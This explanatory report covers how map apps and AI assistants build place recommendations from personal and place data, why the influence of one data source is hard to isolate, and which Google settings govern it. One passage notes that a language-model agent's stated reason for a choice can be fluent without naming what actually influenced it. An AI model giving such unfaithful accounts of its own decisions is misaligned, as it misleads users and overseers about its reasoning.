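# Why users of recommendation apps cannot see which personal data shaped their results, and the transparency tools that exist

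## What a place recommendation is made from

A recommender system is software that selects or orders the items a user sees. Map apps such as Google Maps, review sites such as Yelp and AI assistants such as Google's Gemini use these systems to suggest restaurants, hotels, museums and shops, which researchers call "points of interest". The suggestions draw on place data, such as a business's address, opening hours, photos, ratings and reviews, and on personal data, which is information relating to an identifiable person, such as searches, bookings, location records and inferred tastes. Users seldom learn which of their own data changed the list they see. The data sources also change as companies revise their products, settings and contracts.

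A traveller who types "dinner near my hotel" into a map app doesn't say which hotel, what kind of food, what price or how far they will walk, so the app has to fill those gaps from data. The data available for the same request can change, as it did in Google Maps in August 2026. Daniel (2026), in *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more*, announced that Ask Maps, the app's conversational feature, could suggest things to do "near the hotel" by using the hotel reservation in the user's Gmail. The connection is off until the user turns it on. When Ask Maps launched in March, the same executive had said that its recommendations drew only on Maps data and not on services like Gmail, according to TechSpot's *Google Maps gets conversational with Gemini-powered "Ask Maps"*.

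### From the tap to the ranked list

Engineers at Amap, Alibaba's map app in China, have published unusually detailed accounts of how the app builds such a list. *Guess Where You Go* (Zhai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind a card on Amap's home screen. Several "recall channels" fetch candidate places, which then go through a coarse ranking, a fine ranking and a re-ranking.

A cascade of this kind would handle the dinner request roughly as follows. The app collects the context, which at Amap means the user's profile, recent behaviour and current location, the time, and circumstances such as the weather. Each recall channel then fetches places by its own rule; one might return restaurants within walking distance of the hotel, and another might return places popular with people who have similar habits. The coarse ranking uses a quick calculation to discard most of these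 places. The fine ranking uses more computation to score each one that remains. Re-ranking then adjusts the order, which Amap does using trending topics and seasonal patterns. The whole cascade takes about 20 milliseconds.

The score is a forecast of behaviour. Zhai and colleagues write the task as estimating

P(next place | h, l, s)

where h is the user's sequence of past visits with their times, l is the user's current location, and s is the situation, a bundle that includes the weather, holidays and the user's profile. A high score for a noodle bar means that this user, here and now, will probably tap on it or go there. It is no judgement of the noodles. Amap tunes its cascade for clicks and for users who come back. Personal data enters the expression at h, at l and, through the profile, at s, and a single number comes out.

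Newer systems use a language model for part of this work. *GeoGR* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives every Amap place a three-part code, a little like a postal address. Places that share the first part are on average 32 kilometres apart, and those that share all three are about 1.3 kilometres apart. The model receives the user's profile, the 32 most recent interactions, the location, the time and the search query, then generates the code of the most likely next place one part at a time. According to *HF-SID* (2026), candidates generated this way still go through fine ranking and re-ranking on Amap's home page.

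Text and photos come last, but they can affect which places users tap. In a one-week test on restaurants, local services and tourist sights, the place codes in *HF-SID* raised conversions (actions beyond the tap) by more than 6%, but clicks by less than 1%. *HF-SID* attributes the difference to people tapping largely because of the title and cover image, and only afterwards considering whether the place is within reach and of the right kind. If that is right, the taps recorded in a user's history are partly reactions to photos.

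Google's *Fostering accountability through transparency* names relevance, distance and prominence as the main factors in how Maps orders results, and gives the example of a highly rated business that ranks above a closer one with a lower rating. Google labels paid content, and its *Discover new places & experiences* states that payments from other companies do not influence recommended results.

### Where place data comes from

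Much of the place data would be the same no matter who asked about dinner. Google says its business profiles draw on the public web, including a business's own site, licensed data from third parties, contributions from users and business owners, and its own interactions with the business. For example, a restaurant's owner enters the opening hours, diners upload photos, and another company may supply further details under a licensing agreement, often on undisclosed terms. Yelp supplies data this way as well as running its own app. Companies also share place data between their own services. Waze, Google's driving app, shows business details from its own users, Google and other partners, and Google warns that Waze does not verify what third parties send.

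Companies infer place data too. Google notes that listings may include AI summaries. At Amap, Zhai and colleagues build the code for each place from its text, images, position and the record of which users went there. In their tests, position improved accuracy more than any other single input. Wang and colleagues train their model to treat two places as related when they are within a few kilometres of each other and the same people tend to visit both.

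A recommendation app's description of a restaurant includes data derived from many other people's movements. That data was personal when the app recorded it, but when a traveller asks where to have dinner, the app treats it as information about the restaurant. The boundary between personal data and place data is therefore less clear than the definitions suggest.

### Where personal data comes from

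Users type in some of the personal data behind a place recommendation. This includes the request, as well as their reviews, ratings, saved lists and place labels. Google counts those reviews, ratings, lists and labels among the account data that can personalise AI answers in Maps.

The app also records what the user does. In Wang and colleagues' system, a user's history is a list of timed actions, such as clicking on one place, navigating to another, and booking at a third. Amap uses the 100 most recent interactions to recommend nearby places, according to *IntTravel* (2026). Zhai and colleagues train their model partly on places that the app showed but the user did not tap, though they give this evidence less weight because the user may not have been paying attention.

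Cross-service data is personal data that a company collects in one service and uses in another, such as the hotel booking in Gmail. Google's *See places you might like in Maps* lists searches and Chrome history among the inputs to place suggestions, along with contacts, calendar entries and apps from the phone, all subject to the user's settings. The Gemini assistant can use more data if the user allows it. Google's *How Gemini plans such detailed vacation itineraries for you* gives the example of restaurant suggestions based on food pictures in Google Photos or travel videos that the user looked up on YouTube.

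Third-party data comes from another company, through a purchase, licence, account link or tracking code. Google's inputs include activity that other apps share with it. According to ConductAtlas's excerpt of Yelp's privacy policy, Yelp may receive information about a user from a platform such as Google or Apple when the user signs in through that platform or links an account with it.

A single fact can travel by more than one of these routes. For example, a hotel or booking site sends a confirmation to Gmail, and Ask Maps gets the address from that email. A piece of data's provenance is the record of where it came from and how it changed, which a list of restaurants doesn't show.

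Inferred data consists of conclusions that a company draws from other data. Amap's training material contains hints such as "office worker", and the user profile in Zhai and colleagues' system has separate entries for fixed traits, long-term preferences and recurring needs. Wang and colleagues condense a person's long history into a summary of habits, because processing the full record would take too much computation. A summary that someone often eats Sichuan food on Fridays does not list the individual visits, so the user cannot tell which ones led to that conclusion.

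Zhai and colleagues found something similar when they lengthened the visit history in the prompt. Accuracy largely stopped improving beyond about 50 check-ins. They think this is because the model's learned representation of the user already contains the older habits. An old visit may keep affecting results after it drops out of the visible history, which is one reason the influence of a single record is hard to measure.

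### Research systems and commercial ones

Academic work on place recommendation uses a narrower range of data. *Recommendations in Location-based Social Networks* (Bao, Zheng and colleagues, 2014) sorts the early systems by data source: user profiles, online histories and location histories. *A Survey on Point-of-Interest Recommendations Leveraging Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Höpken and Jannach, 2023) reviews 117 journal papers from 2017 to 2022 and groups the inputs into four categories: the tourist, the place, the interaction between them, and the context. More than half of the papers used check-ins, visits that people choose to announce on a social network such as Foursquare. Friendships and other social ties were the second most common input. More than a third of the papers used only one type of data, and only two used images.

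Check-ins are convenient for researchers but a poor record of what people do. Bellogín, Dietz and colleagues (2025), in *Point of Interest Recommendation*, point out that some of the public collections are more than a decade old, that people leave out visits to clinics or adult venues, and that the data often lack age, gender and the purpose of the trip. The records are also very sparse. The share of possible user–place pairs with an entry can be as low as 0.003% for Foursquare, compared with slightly more than 1.5% of user–film pairs in a standard collection of Netflix ratings.

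A large map app has different data. The Amap dataset in Zhai and colleagues' work covers 10 million users and 83 million places, and the app logs searches, routes and taps without users having to announce a visit. Wang, Höpken and Jannach found no paper that used an online A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of real users get different versions of a system, whereas Amap's engineers report such tests routinely. The academic literature is good evidence that certain kinds of data can improve a recommendation, but large companies probably combine more kinds than it covers. The Amap papers are closer to practice, but they were written by one company's employees about components that raised its own figures, and Google or Yelp may build their systems differently.

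### When an assistant writes the answer

An AI assistant makes suggestions differently. It is a language model that can call other software, such as a map search or a store of user preferences, and it writes its answer in sentences. *Weather- and Location-Aware Agentic Dining Recommendation* (2026) describes a simple one. When a user asks for a good lunch place nearby, the model calls a location service, a weather service and a restaurant search in turn, then uses the results to write a ranked list with reasons. A limit on the number of steps reduces cost and waiting time.

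That design works mainly from place data and the user's location. The agent in *Enhancing Local Life Service Recommendation with Agentic Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) instead starts with the user's long-term preferences, which it retrieves from a stored profile. It combines these with the time and place to infer what the user needs before choosing a category of business.

Stored facts of this sort can be short phrases in ordinary language, and a single one can determine the result. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, includes a simulated user who likes durian and Cantonese food, wants deliveries within 30 minutes and prefers merchants rated at least 4.3. Two of the 42 candidate shops sell the same Cantonese durian dessert, and both deliver in time. One is rated 5.0 and charges 26 yuan, while the other is rated 4.0 and charges 24. The test counts the cheaper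 shop as a wrong answer solely because of its rating. Without the 4.3 threshold in the assistant's memory, the rating would no longer rule that shop out.

The influence of a piece of data is how much the result differs from what it would have been without that data. The test's designers built the case so that one fact would decide the result, but ordinary requests rarely depend on a single fact.

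The assistant fetches its facts in separate steps, so its operator can log which ones it fetched. It is much harder to extract this information from a ranking model that has blended a person's history into one set of numbers. But a fetched fact may make no difference to the recommendation, and the assistant's explanation of its choice also needs caution. The local-services agent must state which feature of the profile triggered its choice, but the language model that made the choice also writes that statement, which can be fluent without naming the factors that really influenced the result.

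### Disclosure, access and explanation

A disclosure is a general statement to all users about what data a system uses and how. For example, Google discloses that Maps "may use data from your Google Account" and that earlier bookings can affect hotel results. The word "may" is reasonable because settings differ between accounts, but it means users cannot tell whether the statement applied to the list on their screen.

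Access means giving a person the data that a company holds about them, usually on request. Google lets Maps users view and delete their Maps history and their conversations with Ask Maps. The traveller might find last month's ramen searches there, but no record of which restaurants, if any, moved up the list because of them.

An explanation states why a particular result appeared for a particular user. Google tried a version of this in 2018 with "Your match", a score for each restaurant. According to Google, as quoted by 9to5Google, the score combined what the company knew about the business with the food preferences the user had selected, the places they had been to, and their ratings and lists. According to Trusted Reviews' *Google Maps on iOS now tells you if you'll like or dislike a restaurant*, users could tap the score to see a reason for it, such as a resemblance to a restaurant they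 had already visited.

This third question usually goes unanswered. The traveller can read that the app may use Gmail to make the list, and can find the hotel booking in the inbox, but still can't tell whether the Thai restaurant ranks second because of the booking, a photo of a curry taken last year, or simply its location around the corner. A reason like the one attached to the match score narrows the possibilities. To check it, the traveller would need a second list made at the same moment without the piece of data in question, which the app doesn't provide.

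## Why the influence of one data source is hard to isolate

An app could easily make the traveller's second list, the one without the hotel booking, if it kept the booking separate from all other data until the final ranking. But according to published accounts of large systems, companies merge records from several services, draw conclusions from them and compress the result into numbers that many products share. Any of these steps can erase the information about where a record came from. Even if an engineer can delete the booking and run the ranking again, the result may be misleading because another source may contain the same information.

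### How a record loses its origin

*Instruction-aware User Embedding via Synergistic Language and Representation Modeling* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ant Group, the company behind the Chinese payment app Alipay, combines data on each user. The data includes payments, activity in the small apps that run inside Alipay, searches typed on the home page and a table of user attributes. Ant can merge these streams into one record because it attaches them all to one identity. A hotel email, a phone's location history and a restaurant search would be combined in the same way once they shared an account. Merging need not erase where each entry came from, since Ant's engineers put markers around each stream so that the input still shows which entries are payments and which are searches.

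The next step replaces records with conclusions. To train their system, Gao and colleagues had a language model read users' histories and write questions and answers about them. In their example, frequent payments at expensive restaurants become the statement that the user "prefers high-end dining establishments". Restaurant searches or hotel bookings could have led to the same statement. At iFood, a Brazilian delivery company, one input to the recommender described in *Personalized Recommendation of Dish and Restaurant Collections on iFood* (2025) depends on whether the company has identified the customer as vegan. That yes-or-no value looks the same whether the customer declared it or software inferred it from past orders.

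Ant's model then reads the marked streams and produces a single list of numbers, called a user embedding, which other software uses to predict what the user will do or like. No position in the list belongs to payments or to searches, since each number can depend on everything the model has read. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (2026), which also uses Alipay payment data, describes compressing long histories into short series of codes to keep the distinctions that help with a task and drop repetition, because adding more raw history brought smaller and smaller gains. Payments for twelve similar dinners might produce much the same code as payments for ten, so deleting two of them could have no effect.

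Different teams then reuse these profiles. *Generalized User Representations for Transfer Learning* (2024) describes a music and podcast recommender that represents each user as 120 numbers, which are available to every later recommendation task. Its engineers retrain the model that produces those numbers once every few months, then the models that depend on it. iFood's engineers also report that several teams reuse their input definitions. A team that receives a finished profile can build a good restaurant ranking without knowing which services supplied the data.

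Sometimes nobody in the company knows which data shaped a result. TechRadar's *Facebook doesn't really know where all your data goes, leak suggests* reports on a leaked document in which Facebook's advertising engineers wrote that they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how the company's systems used data. Another passage, which the Social Science Research Council reproduces from a Vice article, compares user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. The ink is a mixture of the company's own data and data from third parties. The engineers wrote this in 2021 about Facebook's systems, so it isn't evidence about Google Maps or Yelp, but it shows that a company can lose track of where its data came from as well as hide it.

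Even ordinary processing can make data hard to trace. Meta (2025), Facebook's parent company, describes software that tracks data by comparing what goes into a processing step with what comes out. If "Buddhist" goes in and a log entry containing "Buddhist" comes out, the software records a link with high confidence. If "Catholic" and "Christian" go in and only a count of 2 comes out, it finds no match and rates the link as low confidence. A hotel booking goes through much more processing than a simple count before it becomes part of an embedding.

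### Measuring influence by removal

Suppose an engineer has kept the sources apart and can run the ranking at will. The influence of one source on a restaurant's score is then

influence of s = f(D) − f(D without s)

where D is all the data the app uses for this request, s is one source, and f is the score that the ranking model gives the restaurant.

One way to measure the influence of a data source is to compare the results with and without it, but many models require a value for every input, so an engineer has to choose a replacement for the missing data. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) discusses this choice for a bank that refuses a loan. Replacing the applicant's income with the average may satisfy a manager who wants to know why the system refused. Values typical of similar people who got the loan may be more useful to an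 applicant who wants to know what to change. If a recommendation app removes a traveller's location history, the replacement could be a blank, the city centre or the habits of an average visitor, and each could produce a different list.

It also matters whether data is removed from the traveller's own records or from the model's training data. A ranking model applies weights to the traveller's records, and these weights are numbers it learned from everyone's behaviour during training. Ant's model learned from 200 million samples. Suppose past guests with a hotel booking usually ate within a few streets of the hotel, so the model gives bookings a large weight. The traveller's booking then affects the list because of how other guests behaved, and the traveller can neither see nor delete those guests' records.

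Withholding one person's Gmail data without retraining the model shows how that person's Gmail setting affects their results, which is what a traveller needs to know when deciding whether to connect Gmail. A regulator asking whether the company needs Gmail data at all needs to know how the data affects the service as a whole. To find that out, the company would have to remove Gmail data for all users and retrain the model, and the new model might learn to get the same information from location history.

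Researchers have studied the effect of removing data from both the user's history and the training data. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) takes entries out of a user's history to find a set whose removal pushes the top recommendation off the list. *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (2021) estimates how recommendations would change if some of the user's actions had never been in the training data. Retraining the model for every possible set of actions would take too long, so the method uses influence functions, a statistical technique for approximating how a model would have changed. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025), which adopts the same method, gives an example explanation in which the system recommended *John Wick* because the user had liked *Taken* and *The Equalizer*, and would otherwise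 have recommended *Mean Girls*. Although this reads like an experimental result, the effect of removing those two likes is estimated.

A change in score also need not change the order. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a case with three inputs, each worth 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the score

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

The system returns yes whenever the score is at least 1. A₃ never affects this decision, even though it accounts for most of the score when all three inputs are present. Removing it lowers the score from 22 to 2, which is still a yes, and A₃ on its own gives 0, which is a no. In a ranked list, the threshold is the score of the next restaurant. A hotel booking that raised the score of every restaurant in the neighbourhood by the same large amount would not change their order relative to one another.

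### When two sources carry the same information

Removing data sources one at a time can fail to reveal their influence, as an invented example shows. Without personal data, an app scores one restaurant 0.40 and a rival 0.60. An emailed hotel booking raises the first restaurant's score to 0.70, because the traveller is staying around the corner. Location history alone also raises it to 0.70, because the phone spent last night at the hotel. Using both sources adds nothing further, and the rival's score stays at 0.60 throughout. Removing either source therefore leaves the first restaurant ahead, although removing both would put it behind.

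With access to both Gmail and location history, the app scores the restaurant 0.70 and ranks it first. If the traveller disconnects either source alone, the score stays at 0.70, so the removal formula gives each source an influence of zero. But if the traveller disconnects both, the score drops to 0.40 and the rival takes first place. Personal data decided the result, but removing one source at a time does not reveal this.

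*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the same failure in practice when it gave every AI agent in a team an identical twin. Removing agents one by one no longer measured their contributions, because the twin could always do the missing agent's work. The Ant Group results contain a milder case with real user data. Gao and colleagues tested how well their profiles separated users with a given food preference from users without it, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect result is 100%. The full system scored 85.25%. Removing the table of user attributes lowered the score only to 85.12%, which makes the table look almost useless, yet the system scored 81.15% using the table alone. Most of the table's information about food preferences must therefore also be present in the payments, searches and other activity. These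 scores are averages over many users, so the overlap for any one person could be larger or smaller.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort, deals with overlap by averaging. It adds the sources in every possible order, notes how much each one raises the score when it arrives, and takes the mean. Here there are two orders. If the booking comes first, it raises the score from 0.40 to 0.70 and gets 0.30, and location history then adds 0. If location history comes first, it gets the 0.30 and the booking adds 0. Each source therefore receives

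(0.30 + 0) / 2 = 0.15

The two values add up to 0.30, the whole effect of the personal data. The traveller learns that both sources carried relevant information and deserve equal credit, which is more informative than two zeros.

The traveller can't use the 0.15 to predict what will happen if they disconnect Gmail. Nothing would change, even though subtracting 0.15 from 0.70 gives 0.55, which is below the rival's 0.60 and would lead the traveller to expect the restaurant to lose first place. The same value can also arise in the opposite situation, where the app needs the booking to learn which hotel the traveller will use tonight and location history to learn how far they usually walk, and neither fact helps alone.

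| Data the app uses | Score if either source is enough | Score if the app needs both |
|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Booking only | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Location history only | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value of each source | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the right-hand column, switching off either source lowers the restaurant's score by 0.30 and moves it out of first place. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the same point with tables in which two inputs receive 0.5 each, whether either one is enough alone or both are needed. In a related result about whole models, Lei You (2026) proved in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* that a model can have a positive Shapley value even if a mixture of other models could replace it exactly. The Shapley method divides credit fairly, but it was not designed to identify what a system could do without.

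Fernández-Loría and colleagues offer a more useful kind of explanation for a user who wants to know which setting to change. They define an explanation as a set of inputs whose removal changes the decision, with no unnecessary inputs in the set. If either the booking or the location history is enough to produce the recommendation, the only explanation is the two together, so the traveller would have to switch off both. If the app needs both, each source is a separate explanation, and switching off either one changes the result.

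Finding such sets takes many runs of the ranking. Two sources have four combinations, ten have 1,024, and the 100 recent interactions that Amap uses have about 10³⁰. Analysts therefore search selectively or sample, which makes the answer approximate again. Someone outside the company has even less to work with. Lei You also proved that ordinary usage logs, however large, cannot show how unique one model's behaviour is unless all the models receive matching inputs. A traveller's old restaurant lists have a similar weakness, because the time, place and available data all changed from one list to the next. Controlled experiments, which a later section covers, try to keep those conditions constant.

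### The extra layer in an assistant's memory

An AI assistant that keeps notes about its user seems easier to check. The operator can delete a note such as "staying near the harbour until Sunday, likes seafood" and ask the same question again. If a seafood restaurant disappears from the answer, the note influenced the original recommendation.

But the note was itself based on earlier data. The mention of the harbour may come from a hotel email and the mention of seafood from a conversation in March, or both may come from the email if the traveller had booked a table at the hotel's fish restaurant. Unless the software that wrote the note also saved a link to its source, the recommendation can't be traced back further than the note.

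Deleting the email can then give a false result. The note remains, the assistant recommends the same restaurant, and the email appears to have had no influence although it supplied the decisive fact. Methods that divide credit among retrieved items can miss the email's influence in the same way. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) divides credit for an AI-written summary among the documents behind it, and gives zero to any document the system did not retrieve for the query. That rule is sensible for valuing documents, but if an operator applied it to an assistant's memory, the note would get all the credit and the email none. A sound test would delete the email, rebuild every note that might depend on it, and repeat the request. Since a language model may word a note differently each time, the operator would have to run the test more than once to separate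 the email's effect from chance.

### Difficulty, secrecy and expertise

These obstacles would remain even if every company wanted to be open, but other barriers stop many users before they reach them. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three kinds of opacity that people tend to confuse: deliberate concealment by companies and governments, most people's inability to read code, and the mismatch between how large learned models calculate and how humans reason. A remedy for one kind may not reduce the others.

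The overlapping sources and blended profiles belong mostly to the last kind, and publishing the code would not make them understandable. Designers do have some choice in how opaque a system is. Kowald (2024), in *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems*, notes that recommenders based on deep learning can be hard for users to understand, and builds some alternatives on psychological models of human memory. These algorithms have separate components, so a system can show how much each one contributed to a list. They were also more accurate than related methods at recommending music and tags. A map app combines many more kinds of data, so it is unclear how well the approach would work there.

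Users may also lack the expertise to interpret their data. A traveller who received all 120 numbers of a user embedding would have complete access to the profile but learn nothing from it unless someone explained it, and more data would not help. *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (Schelenz, Segal and Gal, 2020) defines transparency partly as giving people information they can understand, which depends on each person's language skills and what they already know.

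Companies can keep even simple facts secret. For example, a company that logs when its assistant opens a traveller's Gmail can easily check whether the assistant did so before answering. The company can withhold that fact while truthfully saying that its ranking model is too complex to explain, and the user can't tell what the company doesn't know from what it chooses not to disclose.

### The case for secrecy and the reply

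One reason companies keep quiet is that a ranking system is expensive to develop, and rivals could copy it from a detailed description of its inputs and weights. This is a good reason to protect the weights, but a much weaker reason not to tell a traveller that the app used a hotel booking, particularly when the company already advertises that it uses bookings. A later section covers how the law on access requests treats trade secrets.

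Manipulation is a more serious concern. *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2022) warns that explanations can expose a system's internal workings to attackers. It describes counterfactual explanations as especially vulnerable because they state which change would alter the result. A restaurant owner who learned that navigation requests from nearby hotels raised a restaurant's rank could pay people to make such requests. An explanation about the traveller's own data gives the owner less to exploit, since the owner can't place a booking in the traveller's inbox. Still, someone could open hundreds of accounts, vary the data in each and collect the explanations, so the risk grows with the amount of detail the explanations give.

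Other people's privacy also limits what a company should reveal. Ge and colleagues give the example of a product recommended because a friend clicked on it. A full explanation would disclose the friend's activity. Similarly, a restaurant app might reveal where a colleague had dinner. The company could mention "people with similar habits" instead, which protects the colleague but tells the user much less.

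A confidentiality clause in a licensing agreement may also forbid a company to name its data supplier or describe the data, and the company can't lift that restriction alone. But the company agreed to those terms, and in future contracts it could negotiate the right to disclose at least the category of data.

Meta's history suggests that companies can track where data came from if they design their systems to log it. The company spent several years cataloguing millions of data tables, pieces of code and AI models. Asking each team to report its own data flows had proved slow, so Meta then built tracking into the software libraries that its systems share. The resulting map links a table to the inputs derived from it and to the models trained on them. *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes how Meta extended the tracking to the assistant in its AI glasses,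 recording which version of a model the app called, what went in and what came back. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, by Jha and Aydin, describes a map with billions of links. These are Meta's accounts of its own tools, but their contrast with its engineers' complaint in 2021 suggests that much of the earlier confusion came from how the company had built its systems.

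Meta made the map for its developers and for checking compliance, and its posts don't describe a version for users. Such a map also wouldn't establish how much a data source influenced a result. In the hotel example, a perfect log would show that the booking and the location history both reached the ranking model, but not that either alone would have been enough. The traveller could still use the log to check whether the app used Gmail for this particular list, but keeping it would create another detailed record about them.

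To measure each source's influence, the company would have to rerun the ranking with different sources left out. Amap's cascade takes about 20 milliseconds per run. At that speed, testing all four combinations of two sources would take less than a tenth of a second, and testing all 1,024 combinations of ten sources would take about 20 seconds. A company might reasonably refuse to do that for every search, but it could do it for a user who asked. The estimate assumes that the app can leave out each source when it ranks results. If last year's bookings are already part of an embedding, the company must first rebuild the profile without them, which it can do only if it has kept a record of the data used to build it.

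## What company policies and settings disclose

A traveller can't see Google's internal logs but can read its privacy policy, its help pages and the settings in their own account. The policy sets out what Google may do with personal data across its services, the help pages explain particular features, and the settings show which choices apply to this traveller. From these, the traveller can learn that Google may use a hotel booking in Gmail to suggest restaurants, but not whether it did so when they asked about dinner.

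Settings are the most informative of these sources because they are specific to one account and can sometimes show that certain data wasn't used. If the traveller has never connected Gmail to Maps, then according to Google, Ask Maps didn't read the booking email. But the same information may reach Ask Maps through another setting, which the traveller also has to know about.

### Google's statement about Maps

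Google says publicly that Maps results are based mainly on relevance, distance and prominence, and that it may also use account data such as Web & App Activity and device information. Web & App Activity is a setting that saves what people do in Google's services, including their searches. Google doesn't explain how the account data relates to the three factors. A history of searches for Sichuan food might change which restaurants count as relevant, or it might affect the ranking separately. Google also doesn't define prominence or say which factor matters most.

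In the same statement, Google is more specific about Waze, listing the factors in order of importance: distance to the place, how well it matches the search, and its prominence and popularity. Google can therefore publish an order for at least one map search, but an order for Maps might be harder to give. Google says that the importance of each signal on YouTube depends on the individual user, and the same could be true of a Maps list that draws on many kinds of account data. For hotel searches, Google mentions "dozens of factors" and tells users who want to control what they see to adjust their Gmail settings, among others.

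Google's help page on the AI features in Maps has a longer list. Google says that if a person saves their Maps history, it can personalise answers using their past searches, the places they got directions to and their earlier conversations with Ask Maps. It can also use their Search history and information from connected apps such as Gmail. All personalisation depends on the country and on a further setting. A user who checks all these conditions can learn which data could have affected an answer, but not which data did.

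### Permission before use

Personal Intelligence lets Google's AI products use a person's data from other Google services. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails*, Google introduced it in January 2026 and opened it to all US users in March, in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. Its arrival in Maps shows that a permission can exist long before the feature that uses it.

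When Ask Maps launched in March, Google said that its answers relied only on Maps data. By April, Google was telling users on a help page that connecting Gmail or Google Photos would let all "Search services", including Maps, access them. A careful reader might have concluded that Maps was already using hotel bookings to choose restaurants, which would have been wrong if Ask Maps still worked as Google had described it in March.

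On 21 July, Sharma and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google Maps is laying the groundwork for its smartest update yet*, reported that a test version of the Maps app contained text mentioning reservations and flights from connected apps. They also opened two new settings pages, though neither finished loading, and warned that features found this way may never reach the public. The feature launched on 6 August with the Gmail connection that Daniel announced. 9to5Google's *Ask Maps in Google Maps rolling out Personal Intelligence, real-time transit* (2026) confirmed that it was optional and that Calendar would follow.

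Personal Intelligence has been part of Maps since August 2026, at least in Ask Maps. The announcement doesn't cover ordinary Maps searches. The April permission was broad enough to include them, but users can't tell from it whether those searches draw on Gmail.

Whether users can connect their data to an app, and whether a particular feature can use that data, can also depend on the country. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (anoni.net community, 2026) compares how Google's lists of supported regions apply to Taiwan. On 1 November, Google listed Taiwan among the places where people could connect Gmail to Search services, including Maps, but not among those where Ask Maps supported the Gmail connection. A user in Taipei could therefore give Maps access to an inbox that Ask Maps wasn't yet supposed to use.

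Something similar happened with data going from Maps to Gemini. Sharma and AssembleDebug noted in July that Google's list of sources for Personal Intelligence already included saved data from Maps. On 22 October, Google announced that Gemini "can now" refer to a user's Maps searches and saved places. The Japanese article *Gemini「パーソナル インテリジェンス」Google マップ追加&カレンダー連携強化* (石井 [Ishii], 2026) reports the announcement and Google's example, in which a user asks for the name of the shop where they ate matcha ice cream in Kyoto last year, and whether it is still open at this hour. Gemini works out the answer from their photos and from Maps. It is unclear from these documents whether Gemini had been using Maps data since July. "Can now" might mean that Google had started using the data, or that it had improved how it used it.

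### Two new settings

In late May 2026 Google began to change the settings that control whether it saves users' activity and uses it for recommendations. According to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, Web & App Activity and Search Personalization used to control both. For Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News, two independent settings now replace them. Search Services History controls what Google saves, and Personalized Recommendations controls whether Google tailors results.

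Google carries over each person's earlier choices to the new settings. If Web & App Activity and Search Personalization were both on, both new settings are on. Someone who had only Web & App Activity on gets only the new history setting. The history can now also include images, files and recordings, depending on an option called Save Media.

Separate controls let a traveller keep a record of restaurants they looked up without letting Google tailor suggestions to it. But the change is rolling out gradually, which has made Google's documents harder to use for now. Google warns on its help pages that Web & App Activity still governs accounts that haven't switched, so two people could need different instructions to stop the same use of their data. Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over search history and personalization* (2026) pointed out that the setting also governs some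 other Google services even after the switch. Google's public statement about Maps recommendations names only Web & App Activity, the old setting.

Settings also vary by location and account type. For accounts managed by schools and universities, Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* gives 2027 as the expected launch date in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. Google's *About DMA and your linked services* describes how people in the EU can also choose which Google services to link, a choice covered in a later section.

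### Gemini's connected apps

Users manage the Gemini assistant's connections separately from those for Search services. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists six: Workspace, Search services, Contacts, Wallet, Photos and YouTube. These groups are broad. Workspace includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive and chat messages, and Search services include Maps, Shopping and News. Google warns that the data may concern health, religion or other sensitive topics.

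Google excludes Timeline, a detailed record of the places a person visits with their phone, from Gemini's connection to Maps. According to Google, Maps itself can use Timeline when it suggests places to go.

Despite the exclusion, Gemini can still find out where a person has been. Depending on the user's settings, Google uses their photos to infer places they have visited, partly by associating their face with the location and time of each picture. It also uses location information from the device, the IP address and the content of connected apps, and a hotel confirmation in Gmail includes the hotel's name. As with the booking and the location history in the earlier example, the same information may remain available from another source after one is removed.

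According to the same page, Gemini will have access to any new data that someone adds to a connected app. This wording covers both tomorrow's emails, which most users would expect, and kinds of data that the app doesn't hold today, which they might not. A person who connects Wallet because of a boarding pass is also agreeing to give Gemini access to whatever Google decides to keep there later, and Google already mentions payment methods and details of linked financial accounts.

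Gemini also passes information from connected apps to other services when it needs them, such as Maps when a user asks for directions, and Google's general privacy policy then applies. None of this identifies the data behind a particular answer, so users depend on any source references Gemini attaches, which a later section examines.

### What remains after a setting is off

Google's help pages suggest that a traveller could not reliably find out which data shaped a recommendation by turning settings off and looking for a change, because each setting leaves some data in use even when it is off. The relevant pages are *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services*, *Find & manage Search Services History*, and those about connecting apps to Search services and to Gemini.

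| What the user turns off | What Google can still use |
|---|---|
| Personalized Recommendations | Current location, language, device type and recent searches, as well as saved places and home and work addresses |
| Search Services History | Older history that the user hasn't deleted, and recent searches for a time |
| Gmail's connection to Search services | Data from Gmail that is already in Search Services History |
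| Gmail's connection to Gemini | Data from Gmail that is already in Gemini's activity record, and past chats if the Memory setting is on |

Recent searches are personal data, but Google treats them as part of the user's current context, so it can use them even when Personalized Recommendations is off. A traveller who looks up ramen, turns the setting off and then searches for dinner may get results influenced by the ramen search, although Google would not call those results personalised.

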